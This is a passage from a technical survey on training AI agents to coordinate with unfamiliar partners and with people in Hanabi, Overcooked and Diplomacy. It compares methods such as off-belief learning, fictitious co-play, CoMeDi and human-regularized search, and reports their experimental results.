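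When all levels train together, every agent's partner keeps changing and starts out playing almost randomly. The agent therefore meets more situations and can infer less from its partner's moves, so it has to rely more on what hints literally show. Cui and colleagues checked this by training a network to predict hidden cards from level-1 agents' moves. The network was less accurate when the moves came from many stages of training than when they came only from the finished agent. Training the levels together cut the rate of lost games with unfamiliar level-4 partners to 0.6%.

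### What the method costs

Fully grounded play gives up useful conventions. In Hanabi self-play, level 1 scores about 3 points lower than level 4. Higher levels recover most of the loss, but designers then have to agree on how many levels to train as well as on a base policy.

Off-belief learning also requires a lot of computing time and a simulator that can start from invented situations. Forkel and colleagues report that one run of their six-level version for two players took more than 240 hours on a single graphics processor, while self-play with a large entropy bonus took more than 40 hours. The simpler self-play method also scored slightly higher when its agents were paired with agents from other training runs.

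The proof that all runs reach the same policy does not guarantee a good result in every game. In one version of Yokai, Chirra and colleagues report that level-4 off-belief agents averaged 4.5 when paired with their own copies and 2.8 when paired with agents from other runs. Other-play agents averaged 6.6 and 4.8 in the same pairings.

Off-belief agents also don't form new conventions during play. For example, in the OvercookedV2 kitchens where cooks can test signals, a level-1 agent would still treat a signal as a random move even after the signal had worked several times. Hu and colleagues point out that people often create conventions mid-game, and that getting agents to do this will require new methods.

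### Can people predict an off-belief agent?

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that other-play and off-belief learning both assume agents can coordinate once training suppresses arbitrary conventions. The approach works well between Hanabi agents trained by the same method. Another program can predict their policy by doing the same calculation, but people cannot do that calculation during a game. They would struggle to work out, for example, whether an off-belief agent will name a colour or a rank first.

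People also do not play in a fully grounded way. Even beginners hint at a card to get it played, whereas a level-1 agent will often wait for a second hint before playing it. Higher-level agents should suit people better, since they assume that a partner shares useful facts and avoids bad moves. But Hu and colleagues note that people choose discards to be as predictable as possible, and that off-belief learning does not capture this.

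Dizdarević and colleagues also tested how well agents predicted moves in human games they had not seen. The level-4 agent had a cross-entropy error of 1.33, compared with 0.54 for the human proxies. This means the level-4 agent gave the moves people actually made a probability of about 26%, as a geometric average, while the proxies gave them about 58%. Better prediction did not always go with better cooperation. An agent that only imitated the released games had an error of 0.86 but averaged 2.12 points with the proxies, while the agent that averaged 19.41 had an error of 10.82.

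The test also measures how well agents predict people, not the reverse. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) found that people gave off-belief agents some of the highest ratings as teammates, but those ratings combined predictability with qualities such as trust.

Chirra and colleagues' tests give the clearest evidence that agents can coordinate well with each other but poorly with people. They paired several kinds of agent with Dizdarević and colleagues' human proxies. The original level-4 off-belief agents averaged 23.76 with each other and 19.70 with the proxies. Forkel and colleagues' newer level-6 agents averaged slightly higher with each other, at 24.32, but only 14.92 with the proxies. The two sets differed in both learning algorithm and number of levels, so either could explain the drop. Agents trained with a large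 entropy bonus averaged 24.43 with each other but 11.64 with the proxies, no better than the 13.60 that ordinary self-play agents scored with them.

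## Who adjusts: agents that adapt to a partner and agents that steer one

Other-play and off-belief learning prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners trained by the same method, but people are not trained that way. Another approach is to train one agent with many different partners so that it learns to adapt to each one. An agent can also steer its partner by keeping to a better strategy until the partner adopts it.

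### Practising with a pool of partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced fictitious co-play, which has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, changing only the random seed. Save three versions of each: the untrained network, the agent when it reaches half its final score, and the finished agent.
2. Train one new agent with partners drawn at random from these 96. The partners no longer learn, so only the new agent can adjust.

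The new agent is a best response to the pool as a whole:

π* = arg max (1/96) Σ J(π, πᵢ),

where the sum runs over the 96 partners πᵢ. Finished agents from separate runs may go round a kitchen in opposite directions, so they give the new agent practice with different conventions. The earlier versions give it practice with weaker partners, at no extra training cost.

A single policy can still treat partners differently if it remembers what they have done. Suppose half the pool always plays A and half always plays B in the earlier game, where matching on A scores 8 and matching on B scores 10. An agent with no memory does best by always playing B, which averages 5 points a round. An agent that plays B once and then copies its partner's last move averages 8.6 points a round over ten rounds. The agents in the Overcooked experiments had memory, so they could in principle learn to adapt like this.

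Strouse and colleagues then changed the pool to see what mattered. The table shows average deliveries in games of 540 timesteps, across five kitchens.

| Test partner | All three versions | Finished agents only | Finished agents with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

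The score with the proxy fell by more than half when the pool contained only finished agents, even though these still had 32 separately learned strategies. Much of the benefit therefore came from practice with unskilled partners rather than from a wider range of conventions among skilled ones. Varying the networks as well as keeping the early versions did not improve the results further.

Strouse and colleagues also tested the agents with 114 people recruited online. Each person played 20 one-minute games with varying agents and kitchens, and after every second game said which of the last two partners they preferred. The fictitious co-play agent made more deliveries with people than the self-play agent, an agent from a population that trained together, and an agent trained with a clone of human play (p < .001 for each). People also preferred it to all three (p < .05). The version trained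 only with partners that had finished training again did much worse.

The agents' movements suggest why. People often stood still, but skilled self-play partners rarely do, so most agents had no practice with a stationary partner. People and the fictitious co-play agent also both used the two pots about equally (the agent used one pot 55.5% of the time), while the other agents strongly preferred one pot.

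The comparison with human data could have been stronger. Strouse and colleagues recorded five human games per kitchen and split the data evenly between the clone and the proxy, whereas Carroll and colleagues had 12 to 17 games per kitchen. The results from Strouse and colleagues show that a varied pool can beat a clone made from a few games. A better clone might have closed some of the gap, and they suggest combining the two approaches.

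### Partners who want something else

Every trained partner in a fictitious co-play pool learned by pursuing the game's reward. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, object that people may have other preferences. In their example, a kitchen called Distant Tomato, cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes. Tomato soup takes many extra steps, so every agent in the pool learned to make only onion soup. When a partner began filling a pot with tomatoes, the agent trained with that pool added onions, producing a mixed soup worth nothing.

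The partner's plan was slower than making onion soup, but helping with it would still have earned points. The best response is to go along with the second-best option, as with a partner who always plays A.

Yu and colleagues therefore fill half the pool with partners who have preferences of their own. They list events in the game, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and give each partner random weights for them. The partner's private reward is

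R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …,

where φ₁, φ₂ and so on record which events happen, and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on may be positive or negative. Each such partner trains with a companion that pursues the game's real reward. The researchers discard partners that behave too much like others, then train the final agent for the real reward with everyone left in the pool. They call the method hidden-utility self-play.

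They also prove that any fixed policy is a best response under some private reward. This guarantee is weak, because a private reward that is always zero makes every policy a best response. The method's usefulness in practice depends on whether random weights on a designer's list of events produce partners who resemble people.

In Distant Tomato, the new agent averaged 278 points with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, while agents from three other pool methods averaged at most 23. With human proxies in the original onion kitchens, it scored slightly higher than the others in Asymmetric Advantages and about the same as the best of them elsewhere. Yu and colleagues think the proxies reproduce only a small part of what people do, so testing with them could not show much of a difference.

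They then recruited 60 volunteers and divided them among five kitchens. The volunteers first explored freely and ranked the agents by how helpful they were, clearly preferring the new agent. They then played for a high score. The new agent scored about the same as the others in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, and significantly higher in Counter Circuit.

In Distant Tomato, the new agent correctly added a tomato to a partly filled tomato pot 1.41 times per game on average, which none of the other agents ever did. It put the wrong ingredient in such a pot 0.21 times per game, compared with about 0.4 for the others. When people chose onions, it scored 340 and the fictitious co-play agent scored 344, so practising with partners that prefer tomatoes had barely lowered its score.

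The new agent's largest gain came in a kitchen called Many Orders, where it averaged 383 points and the next best agent averaged 324. The other agents mostly ignored the middle of three pots, while the new agent collected 5.6 soups per game from it. This improvement may have little to do with people's tastes, since an agent whose partners have odd habits sees more of the kitchen.

### Finding conventions that clash

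Random seeds and random preferences do not guarantee a wide range of conventions, since separate runs may settle on the same one. Designers can reward new agents for acting differently from earlier ones, but agents can act differently and still be compatible, as when two cooks take different routes without getting in each other's way. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, count two conventions as different only if partners score badly when each follows a different one.

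Their method, CoMeDi, builds a pool one convention at a time. Each new convention π maximizes

J(π, π) − α J(π, π*) + β M(π, π*),

where π* is the earlier convention that works best with π. The first term rewards a high self-play score. The second penalizes a high score with π*, which pushes the new convention away from the old ones. The numbers α and β set how much the second and third terms count.

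Without the third term, an agent can satisfy this formula by sabotage. For example, a cook starts by putting a plate in a strange place. A partner with the same training picks it up, and the two then cook normally. If the plate stays where it is, the cook treats the partner as an outsider and ruins the game. The pair appears to have a new convention, but it may cook exactly as an earlier pair did after the opening signal. Training with such a saboteur would prepare an agent poorly for working with people.

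The third term, M, is the score from what Sarkar and colleagues call mixed-play. For a random number of timesteps, the program moves the cooks with a mix of actions from self-play and from games with π*. Both cooks then follow the new convention for the rest of the game, and π learns from the points they earn. The agent can no longer conclude from an untouched plate that its partner is an outsider, so if it sabotaged the game, it would often lose points with its own partner.

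A test of mixed-play used a game in which two players on a line of five positions must move every turn and score by landing together. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. Without mixed-play, a player stepped off in 16% of games between the first and second conventions. With a mixed-play weight of β = 0.5, this never happened, and the self-play score rose from 1.62 to a perfect 2. With β = 1, however, the second convention played exactly like the first in 24% of their games together, so too much mixed-play can make the conventions less distinct.

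For Overcooked, Sarkar and colleagues trained one agent on eight conventions. It learned to play well with a copy of itself and to imitate whichever convention fitted the situation. They then asked 25 people to play the Coordination Ring layout with this agent and three other agents.

| Agent | Average score with people |
|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 3.68 |
| CoMeDi without mixed-play | 2.48 |
| Pool chosen for different actions | 2.24 |
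| Self-play | 2.08 |

CoMeDi beat each of the others (p < .001). It also beat the average of 3.25 with an expert human partner, though the evidence for that difference is weaker (p = .045). The low score without mixed-play suggests that a pool containing saboteurs is little better than no pool.

The researchers also used a classifier to identify the conventions in 5,000 recorded situations from these games. It matched 2,349 of them to one convention with more than 50% probability. Half of those matched the first convention, which came from ordinary self-play, and 20 of the 25 people followed it more than any other. Yet the self-play agent had the lowest score. Nobody kept to one convention throughout, so the self-play agent may have failed mainly when people departed from the convention they otherwise shared with it. However, the situations came from games with the CoMeDi agent, which may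 have drawn people towards habits it had learned.

### Choosing partners the agent handles badly

An agent that draws partners at random spends much of its training with ones it already plays well with. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, search for partners that still cause trouble. They first train a generative model on 100,000 simulated cooperative games. Given 16 numbers, the model plays as one particular partner, and changing the numbers changes the partner's strategy. A second program, the adversary, then learns which numbers to choose to maximize

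regret = J(P, P) − J(P, C),

where P is the generated partner and C is the agent in training.

The adversary selects partners with high regret, which can play well but not yet with this agent. As the agent improves with one kind of partner, the adversary moves on to another. Minimizing J(P, C) alone would favour useless partners, such as one that stands still in a corner. Such a partner has zero regret because it also scores nothing with its own copy.

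CoMeDi also looks for low scores between unfamiliar players, which led its agents to sabotage games. In the newer method, the adversary cannot alter the generative model and can only choose among the partners it produces. Because the model learned from cooperative games, it doesn't produce saboteurs, but it is also unlikely to produce human habits that none of the simulated agents had.

Forty people recruited online each played one round with each of six agents. The study used Counter Circuit and a harder version in which cooks choose between onions and tomatoes. In the harder version, the new agent scored 38% more than the previous best method, which draws partners at random from a generative model. In Counter Circuit, its score did not differ significantly from that method's or from that of another strong pool method. Chaudhary and colleagues suspect that all three scored close to the maximum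 there.

In both kitchens, the new agent also beat fictitious co-play, CoMeDi and an agent trained with a human clone. One p-value is about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which is implausibly small for a comparison involving 40 people, so the 38% difference is more informative than the significance tests.

Kang and colleagues create varied partners more efficiently by giving each one something to avoid. Their method, state blocking, picks a situation that has come up in training and penalizes the partner more as the game gets closer to it. For example, a cook who loses points near one side of the kitchen learns to take the other route. The main agent plays half its games with a copy of itself and half with these partners. It always pursues the game's real reward and must adapt without knowing what its partner is avoiding.

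A partner that avoided essential situations, such as picking up a dish, would be useless, so the method estimates how much blocking each situation lowers the expected score and gradually stops blocking those that lower it most. A blocked situation works much like a hidden preference, but designers do not have to list events in advance.

Each cell in the table gives the average score with a copy of the agent, followed by the average with agents from other runs.

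| Layout | Fictitious co-play | State blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 224 / 227 | 257 / 256 |
| Coordination Ring | 159 / 166 | 333 / 316 |
| Forced Coordination | 128 / 140 | 193 / 160 |
| Counter Circuit | 103 / 107 | 246 / 168 |

Fictitious co-play agents scored about as well with strangers as with their own copies, but not very well with either. State blocking raised both scores in every kitchen. In Counter Circuit, the score with strangers fell from 168 to 38 when the researchers removed the blocked partners, and to 69 when they removed the copies. The agent seems to need both a skilled partner who pursues the real goal and partners with odd habits.

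In a test with 40 people, the state-blocking agent had the highest score in all five original kitchens. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings for smooth cooperation. The comparison included the cross-environment agents, fictitious co-play, and the method that draws generated partners at random, but not the agent of Chaudhary and colleagues. Kang and colleagues tuned their own method for each environment but followed the published implementations of the others, which may have widened the gap.

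### Coping with every partner or adapting to one

All these methods train a single agent with a pool of partners, and a larger pool does not always improve the agent. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* argues that such an agent tends to become a generalist that plays acceptably with every partner without adapting to any of them. Learning to recognize a partner and switch strategy is harder than finding one tolerable way to play, so training may stop at the easier solution.

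In one signalling game, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 in each of 16 rounds and sends one of four signals. Bob gains a point if he guesses the number and loses one if he is wrong, and either player can sit out a round for zero points. Bob learns the true number after every round, so he could work out which of the 24 possible codes Alice is using. A Bob trained with a small pool of Alices did about as well as one built to identify his partner. Bobs trained with larger pools did worse than the one built to identify his partner, although they had met more of the possible codes.

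The proposed remedy is to divide the pool into groups and train a specialist for each. Two pairs of agents count as similar if their cross-play score is high relative to their average self-play score. During play, a separate network infers what the partner intends, and the program switches to the specialist for the group that fits best. In Overcooked, this outperformed a single agent trained with the whole pool, by a margin that grew with the size of the pool.

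A partner's habits may take more than one game to recognize. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to use a record of recent games. The training data came from 36 agents that had each learned a best response to one partner with hidden preferences. The network learned to predict, from several games by one of these pairs, what the best-response agent would do in a new situation. With a new partner, it starts with an empty record, keeps the last five games and needs no further training.

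When paired with unfamiliar programs, the agent improved over about the first 15 games. When the researchers replaced its partner with one that had different preferences, it recovered within six games. Keeping more than five games in the record lowered its scores, probably because the older games were played before the agent had influenced its partner or followed a pattern that no longer applied.

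Wang and colleagues tested it with 36 people in Coordination Ring. Each person played eight games in a row with each of four agents.

| Agent | Average points with people | Chosen as best partner |
|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 | 18 |
| Varied pool pursuing the game's reward | 53.0 | 8 |
| Imitation of best-response agents | 51.0 | 5 |
| Hidden-utility self-play | 40.5 | 5 |

With program partners in this kitchen, CooT had scored 38.3 and hidden-utility self-play 41.1, so those scores did not predict the large difference with people. It is less clear that CooT's adapting produced this difference. People rated CooT only slightly more adaptive than the varied-pool agent (3.1 against 2.9), and they were also learning about their partner. The eight games they played were also only about half the time CooT took to finish improving with programs.

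### When insisting pays

Unlike the partners in a fictitious co-play pool, people may change their habits to suit the agent. Whether an agent should take advantage of this depends partly on how long it will play with the same person.

Suppose the 8/10 game lasts N rounds, and the partner plays A but switches to B for good after k failed rounds. An agent that plays A throughout earns 8N. An agent that insists on B earns nothing for k rounds and then 10 a round, for a total of 10(N − k). Insisting pays when

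10(N − k) > 8N, or N > 5k.

If the partner gives in after three failures, insisting earns more than going along with A only when the game lasts more than 15 rounds. Over 20 rounds, insisting earns 170 points and going along earns 160. Over 10 rounds, insisting earns 70 and going along earns 80.

This assumes that the partner will eventually switch. Suppose only a fraction q of partners switch after k rounds and the rest never do. If the agent can tell them apart at that point and returns to A with those who haven't switched, its average total payoff is (8 + 2q)(N − k). This exceeds 8N only when N > k(1 + 4/q). If half of all partners switch, the game has to last more than 9k rounds.

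An agent that never gives in averages 10q(N − k). However long the game lasts, it does worse than an agent that plays A unless more than 80% of partners switch. Leading is therefore much safer for an agent that can recognize when its partner will not follow.

Leading a partner also suits Overcooked better than Hanabi, where players lose lives when they misread hints and an agent has few chances to teach a new convention by using it.

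### A robot that estimates whether a person will change

Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, tested a robot arm that decides in this way whether to lead or follow. The main parameter in their model of a person is adaptability, α, the probability that the person switches to the robot's goal when the two are pursuing different goals. In the repeated 8/10 game, such a partner would switch after 1/α failed rounds on average, so insisting would produce a higher total score than following in games longer than about 5/α rounds.

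The robot does not know α at the start. It considers five values from 0 to 1 and updates their probabilities as it watches the person. If the person keeps resisting, low values become more likely and the robot gives way. If the person starts to follow, high values become more likely and the robot continues towards the better goal.

An earlier version of the model described a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. If they push in opposite directions, the table does not move, so a robot designed only to finish the job will give way to a stubborn partner. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, report that teams were more effective when the robot guided adaptable people than when it always adapted to its partner, and that people continued to trust the robot that guided them.

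The arm experiment lacked this natural check. People steered with a joystick, but only the robot's own decisions moved the arm, so a robot rewarded only for the task would ignore their input. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore added a penalty for disagreement. The robot received a reward of 11 for reaching the better goal or 10 for reaching the other, and lost 0.32 for each step of clear disagreement. The extra reward for the better goal therefore offset about three steps of disagreement.

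The task was to clear two bottles from a table. Each of the 51 participants said which bottle they wanted the arm to take first, and the researchers then made the other one the better goal. Each person did the task three times with the same one of three robots. The first robot always went for the better bottle, the second always followed the person's choice, and the third estimated α.

With the robot that estimated α, nine of 16 people ended up at the better bottle in the last trial, and 12 reached it at least once. With the robot that followed them, only two of 17 people ever changed their choice. The robot that always insisted reached the better bottle every time, by design. The insisting robot therefore scored highest on performance, followed by the estimating robot and then the following robot, and both gaps were significant (p ≤ .001).

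The robots ranked differently on trust. People gave the estimating robot an average trust rating of 3.94 out of 5, significantly higher than the insisting robot's (p = .010), and felt they had collaborated better with it (p = .017). The following robot had the highest trust ratings, but they were not significantly higher than the estimating robot's. With only 16 or 17 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference between those two.

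A possible difference in instructions weakens the comparison with the insisting robot. The researchers warned people in the other two groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, but they do not report warning the people whose robot ignored them completely. Some of the lost trust may therefore have come from surprise.

The bottles also stood in symmetrical positions, and nothing about them showed that the robot's choice was better, so people who gave way deferred to the robot without seeing any benefit. A robot that insists might lose less trust when the person can see that the new strategy works, as when a cook finds that passing onions over a counter saves a long walk. If the robot had been wrong about which bottle was better, the same people would have followed it to a worse result.

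## Learning the conventions people already use

An agent that adapts during play has to discover its partner's conventions while the game is already being scored. In Hanabi, it may lose the game before it learns them. The alternative is to give the agent some information about people before it plays with them.

When several conventions are equally good, a training method needs information about which one people use. Suppose two countries have identical roads, but people drive on the right in one and on the left in the other. A method that receives only the rules of the game must produce the same policy for both countries. If that policy drives on the right with probability p, it scores p in the first country and 1 − p in the second, for an average of ½. With n equally good options, of which only one matches the community's choice, the average is 1/n. More computing power cannot raise this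 average, because the rules do not specify which option the community chose.

This limit does not apply to every choice. Anyone who knows the payoffs can pick out the odd lever, and a driver may be able to slow down instead of guessing. An agent can also watch its partner before committing, but then it is using information about people.

### Choosing a convention from a few observations

An agent may need very few observations to learn a group's convention. If it has a simulator, it can learn to play well without watching anyone, and it needs observations only to find out which of the workable conventions the group uses. In the symbol game described earlier, three observations, one for each landmark, are enough to identify which of the 6,840 codes a speaker follows.

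In principle, designers could list every stable convention and choose the one that makes the observed behaviour most likely. That takes too much computation in all but simple games, so Lerer and Peysakhovich add the observations to ordinary self-play. In their method, observationally augmented self-play, each agent maximizes

reward + λ Σ log π(a | s),

where the sum runs over the observed pairs of a situation s and the action a that a group member took in it. Each logarithm is zero if the agent is certain to do the same and strongly negative if it almost never would. The number λ sets how much the observations count.

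The researchers tested this in their traffic game, where each of the ten agents sees only what is near it, gains 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 5 for hitting another agent. They trained a new agent and then placed it among nine others that had already settled on one side of the road. Twenty observed moves, two from each driver, were enough for the new agent to learn the correct side. It scored almost as well as an agent that had trained with the group. An agent that only copied the 20 moves did badly, because they covered too few situations for it to learn to drive.

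Observations can also lead an agent to a convention that self-play would miss. In the Stag Hunt, agents trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt together, so Lerer and Peysakhovich changed the rewards to create partners that did. New agents given a moderate number of observations of those partners often learned to hunt under the original rewards. They then earned more than two agents that had trained together without observations.

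However, forcing an agent to copy its observations throughout training can produce a convention that no real group would follow. Suppose five players each choose A or B and earn a point for every other player who makes the same choice. The only stable outcomes in which nobody randomizes are all five choosing A or all five choosing B. But if training forces one player to choose A, the other four can still settle on B. Designers can avoid this by gradually reducing λ to zero, although a constant λ caused no problems in these experiments.

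The existing groups in all three games were trained programs that followed one convention reliably. People make mistakes and differ from one another, so methods for coordinating with people usually start from a statistical model of many people's play.

### Staying close to human play

The model is usually a clone trained on recorded games. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a way of planning ahead that penalizes moves the clone considers unlikely. The Diplomacy objective of Bakhtin and colleagues, described earlier, applies the same idea. For a player with policy π, it is

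expected reward − λ D(π ∥ τ),

where τ is the clone's policy and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(π ∥ τ) = Σ π(a) log [π(a)/τ(a)].

For each action a, the formula divides the agent's probability of taking it by a person's probability of taking it, as estimated by the clone. It then averages the logarithm of this ratio over the agent's own choices. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and large if the agent often does things that people rarely do.

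For a single decision, the best policy under this objective is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ),

where Q(a) is the expected reward for action a. Suppose people choose X 90% of the time and Y 10% of the time, but Y is worth 1 point more. The table shows how often the agent chooses Y.

| Penalty λ | Agent chooses Y |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% |

With a very large penalty, the agent imitates people, including their mistakes, while with a very small one it takes the better action almost every time. If X and Y were worth the same, the agent would choose them as often as people do, whatever the penalty. The penalty therefore has the most influence when actions earn similar rewards, as equally good conventions do.

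In self-play, a tiny penalty may not be enough to move a pair off the wrong convention, because the partner's behaviour changes too. In the two-driver game, suppose people keep right 99% of the time. If one agent always keeps left and λ is 0.1, the other's best policy is to keep left more than 99% of the time, so the pair can stay with the wrong convention. If λ is 0.2, the other agent keeps left only 60% of the time. The first agent then does better by moving to the right, and the pair abandons the wrong convention.

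Dizdarević and colleagues measured the effect in Hanabi while developing their benchmark. They trained a clone on human games, then continued its training in self-play with different penalties for diverging from the original clone. Their λ is the penalty's share of the objective, from 0 to 1, so its values can't be compared with those above. Their divergence averages over the clone's choices instead of the agent's, which mainly discourages the agent from dropping moves that people make. The table shows how often each agent's most likely move matched the human player's in unseen games, and its results in 5,000 games with a copy of itself.

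| Penalty λ | Human moves predicted | Perfect games | Games scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 143 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 43% | 247 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57% | 1,351 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 63% | 1,821 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66% | 1,280 | 21 |
| 0.70 | 67% | 1,166 | 113 |

The original clone predicted 67% of human moves. Training without a penalty made the agent play more safely with a copy of itself but much less like people, and it coordinated poorly with the clone it had started from. So an agent that starts with human conventions may not keep them. With the largest penalty, the agent stayed very close to the clone and kept some of the clone's tendency to lose games.

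### Tests with Hanabi players

As the Overcooked experiments showed, a best response to a clone can outperform imitation. But a clone may play worse than the people it copies, and an agent that trains with it may learn to exploit its quirks. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, tried to fix both problems by using the penalty at three stages:

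1. **Improve the human model.** They cloned about 240,000 two-player games from Board Game Arena, then let the clone look ahead before each move, with penalties ranging from weak to strong. A new model learned from the resulting games to imitate players of different skill.
2. **Train a partner for it.** The agent learned a best response to the new model, with a small penalty for unusual moves. A move that people make a tenth as often as another had to be worth about 0.23 points more before the agent preferred it.
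3. **Look ahead during the real game.** The finished agent simulated the consequences of its moves to catch serious mistakes in unfamiliar situations, but otherwise stayed close to what it had learned.

The original clone averaged 19.72 with a copy of itself, and the improved model averaged between 21.81 and 22.66, depending on the skill level it imitated. For comparison, Hu and colleagues trained an ordinary best response to the original clone. It averaged 23.19 with that clone, a score they considered suspiciously high for such a weak partner.

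They then recruited 56 people of varying skill through gaming forums, social media and advertisements. They matched each person anonymously with a human expert, the ordinary best-response agent and the three-step agent, in random order. The experts had all played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. Lost games counted as zero.

| Players (number) | With a human expert | With ordinary best response | With three-step agent |
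|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |
| Everyone (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |

Both agents had higher averages than the human experts, though the standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points make the size of this lead uncertain. The two agents did not differ significantly. Beginners and intermediate players scored slightly higher with the simpler agent.

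The experts' results show the value of a shared convention. Two experts playing together averaged 23.14, almost 4 points more than experts did with the three-step agent. Hu and colleagues explain that the expert community has settled on a few well-known sets of conventions, which its members easily recognize. Those experts tend to play on other websites, so the agents had probably seen few of their games. With beginners, who did not know these conventions, the experts did much worse than either agent did.

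In a second test, experts played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents and knowing which one they were playing with. They averaged 22.23 with the three-step agent and 21.21 with the ordinary best response (p = .097). With the three-step agent, 32% of games were perfect, compared with 23% with the best response (p = .058). Both differences favour the three-step agent, but neither is significant at the usual threshold. Hu and colleagues could not run enough games to test the three steps separately, so the source of any improvement is unclear.

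Neither test included an agent trained without human data. Hu and colleagues left out off-belief learning and k-level reasoning because those agents scored only about 16 points with a similar clone, while their own two agents scored about 23. The gap is large, but they measured it with a human model closely related to the ones their agents had trained with.

### Diplomacy: conventions among rivals

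Diplomacy is a different kind of test because its players are also rivals. When two players attack a third, one unit usually moves while another supports it. The support works only if the support order exactly matches the other player's move. Players in the no-press version cannot discuss this, so they have to expect the same division of roles.

A player's score is the square of the number of supply centres they hold, divided by the sum of all seven players' squares. Seven equally good players would average 1/7, or 14.3%. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) report that the self-play program DORA averaged 87% against top human players in 26 two-player games.

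In the seven-player game, one copy of DORA averaged 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, a program built from human games, while one SearchBot averaged 1.1% against six copies of DORA. Each program did better in a group that mostly played the way it did. DORA's result was not simply due to weaker play, because SearchBot should then have done well against six copies of DORA.

DORA also did poorly among copies of itself from a different training run. One copy from either of two runs averaged a score between 3% and 8% when playing with six copies from the other, so self-play had not found a single superior style that people had missed.

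Bakhtin and colleagues later entered DORA in their tournament, where each game had six human players and one program. DORA averaged 13% over 50 games and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who had played at least five. The two human-regularized programs averaged 26% and 27%, and a program that played a best response to a clone averaged 23%. The margins of error were too wide to separate the best-response program clearly from the regularized ones.

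DORA scored close to an equal share, so it did not collapse as self-play agents often do in Hanabi. A Diplomacy player can still capture territory when nobody cooperates, whereas a Hanabi team that misreads its hints may score nothing. But when DORA played with people, it lost the superhuman strength it had shown in the two-player game.

The researchers also trained a program that began with human play but had no penalty for departing from it. As training continued, its moves became less like people's, as in the Hanabi experiment without a penalty. In a mixed group of programs, it averaged 15%, while the two regularized programs averaged 28% and 29%.

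### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Hanabi researchers had mostly tested their agents with private human proxies, which made results hard to compare. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore built a common set of proxies and a benchmark around them. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, all played by people using H-group conventions. They released only 3,079 of these games (1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three) to encourage methods that need little human data.

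The researchers keep the proxies on their own server so that nobody can train with them. A team must register its experiment in advance and gets one evaluation of 1,000 games for each number of players.

There are four proxies, two each for the two-player and three-player versions of the game. Each began as a clone of the play in the full set of training games, then practised in self-play with a penalty for departing from the clone. This practice made them much less likely to score zero in games with their own copies. The rate fell from 11% and 18% to at most 0.1% for the two-player proxies, and from 66% and 76% to at most 0.34% for the three-player proxies.

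Dizdarević and colleagues checked in several ways that the proxies still played like people:

- **Playing with the clones.** The clones usually scored higher with a proxy than with their own copies, so the proxies had kept conventions that the clones understood.
- **Predicting human moves.** The two-player proxies predicted 63% of moves in unseen human games, which was 3 and 8 percentage points below their original clones.
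- **Comparing habits.** People gave a hint on 47% of the turns when they could, and the two-player proxies did so on 45% and 48%. The proxies also knew about as much as people did about the cards they played.
- **Examining a game.** The researchers went through one game move by move and judged that the proxies had followed H-group conventions on 88% of turns.

The first three checks are more informative than the last, which covers a single game. Some of the errors in that game were basic. For example, three times a proxy failed to play a blue 3 that its partner had told it to play.

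The table shows how the first set of agents scored with the proxies. Agents that used human data learned only from the released games, except in the last two rows.

| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | not tested |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Self-play with human penalty | 12.76 | 14.03 |
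| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1, not told | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Clone | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Best response to a clone of the full data | 22.59 | 18.80 |
| Human proxies with each other | 22.76 | 20.86 |

DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no training in Hanabi, chose its moves from a written description of the game. It played only 100 games in each setting because of the cost. In two-player games, its median score was zero even when it had a description of the conventions, so it lost at least half of those games. With three players, it scored higher than every other agent restricted to the released games.

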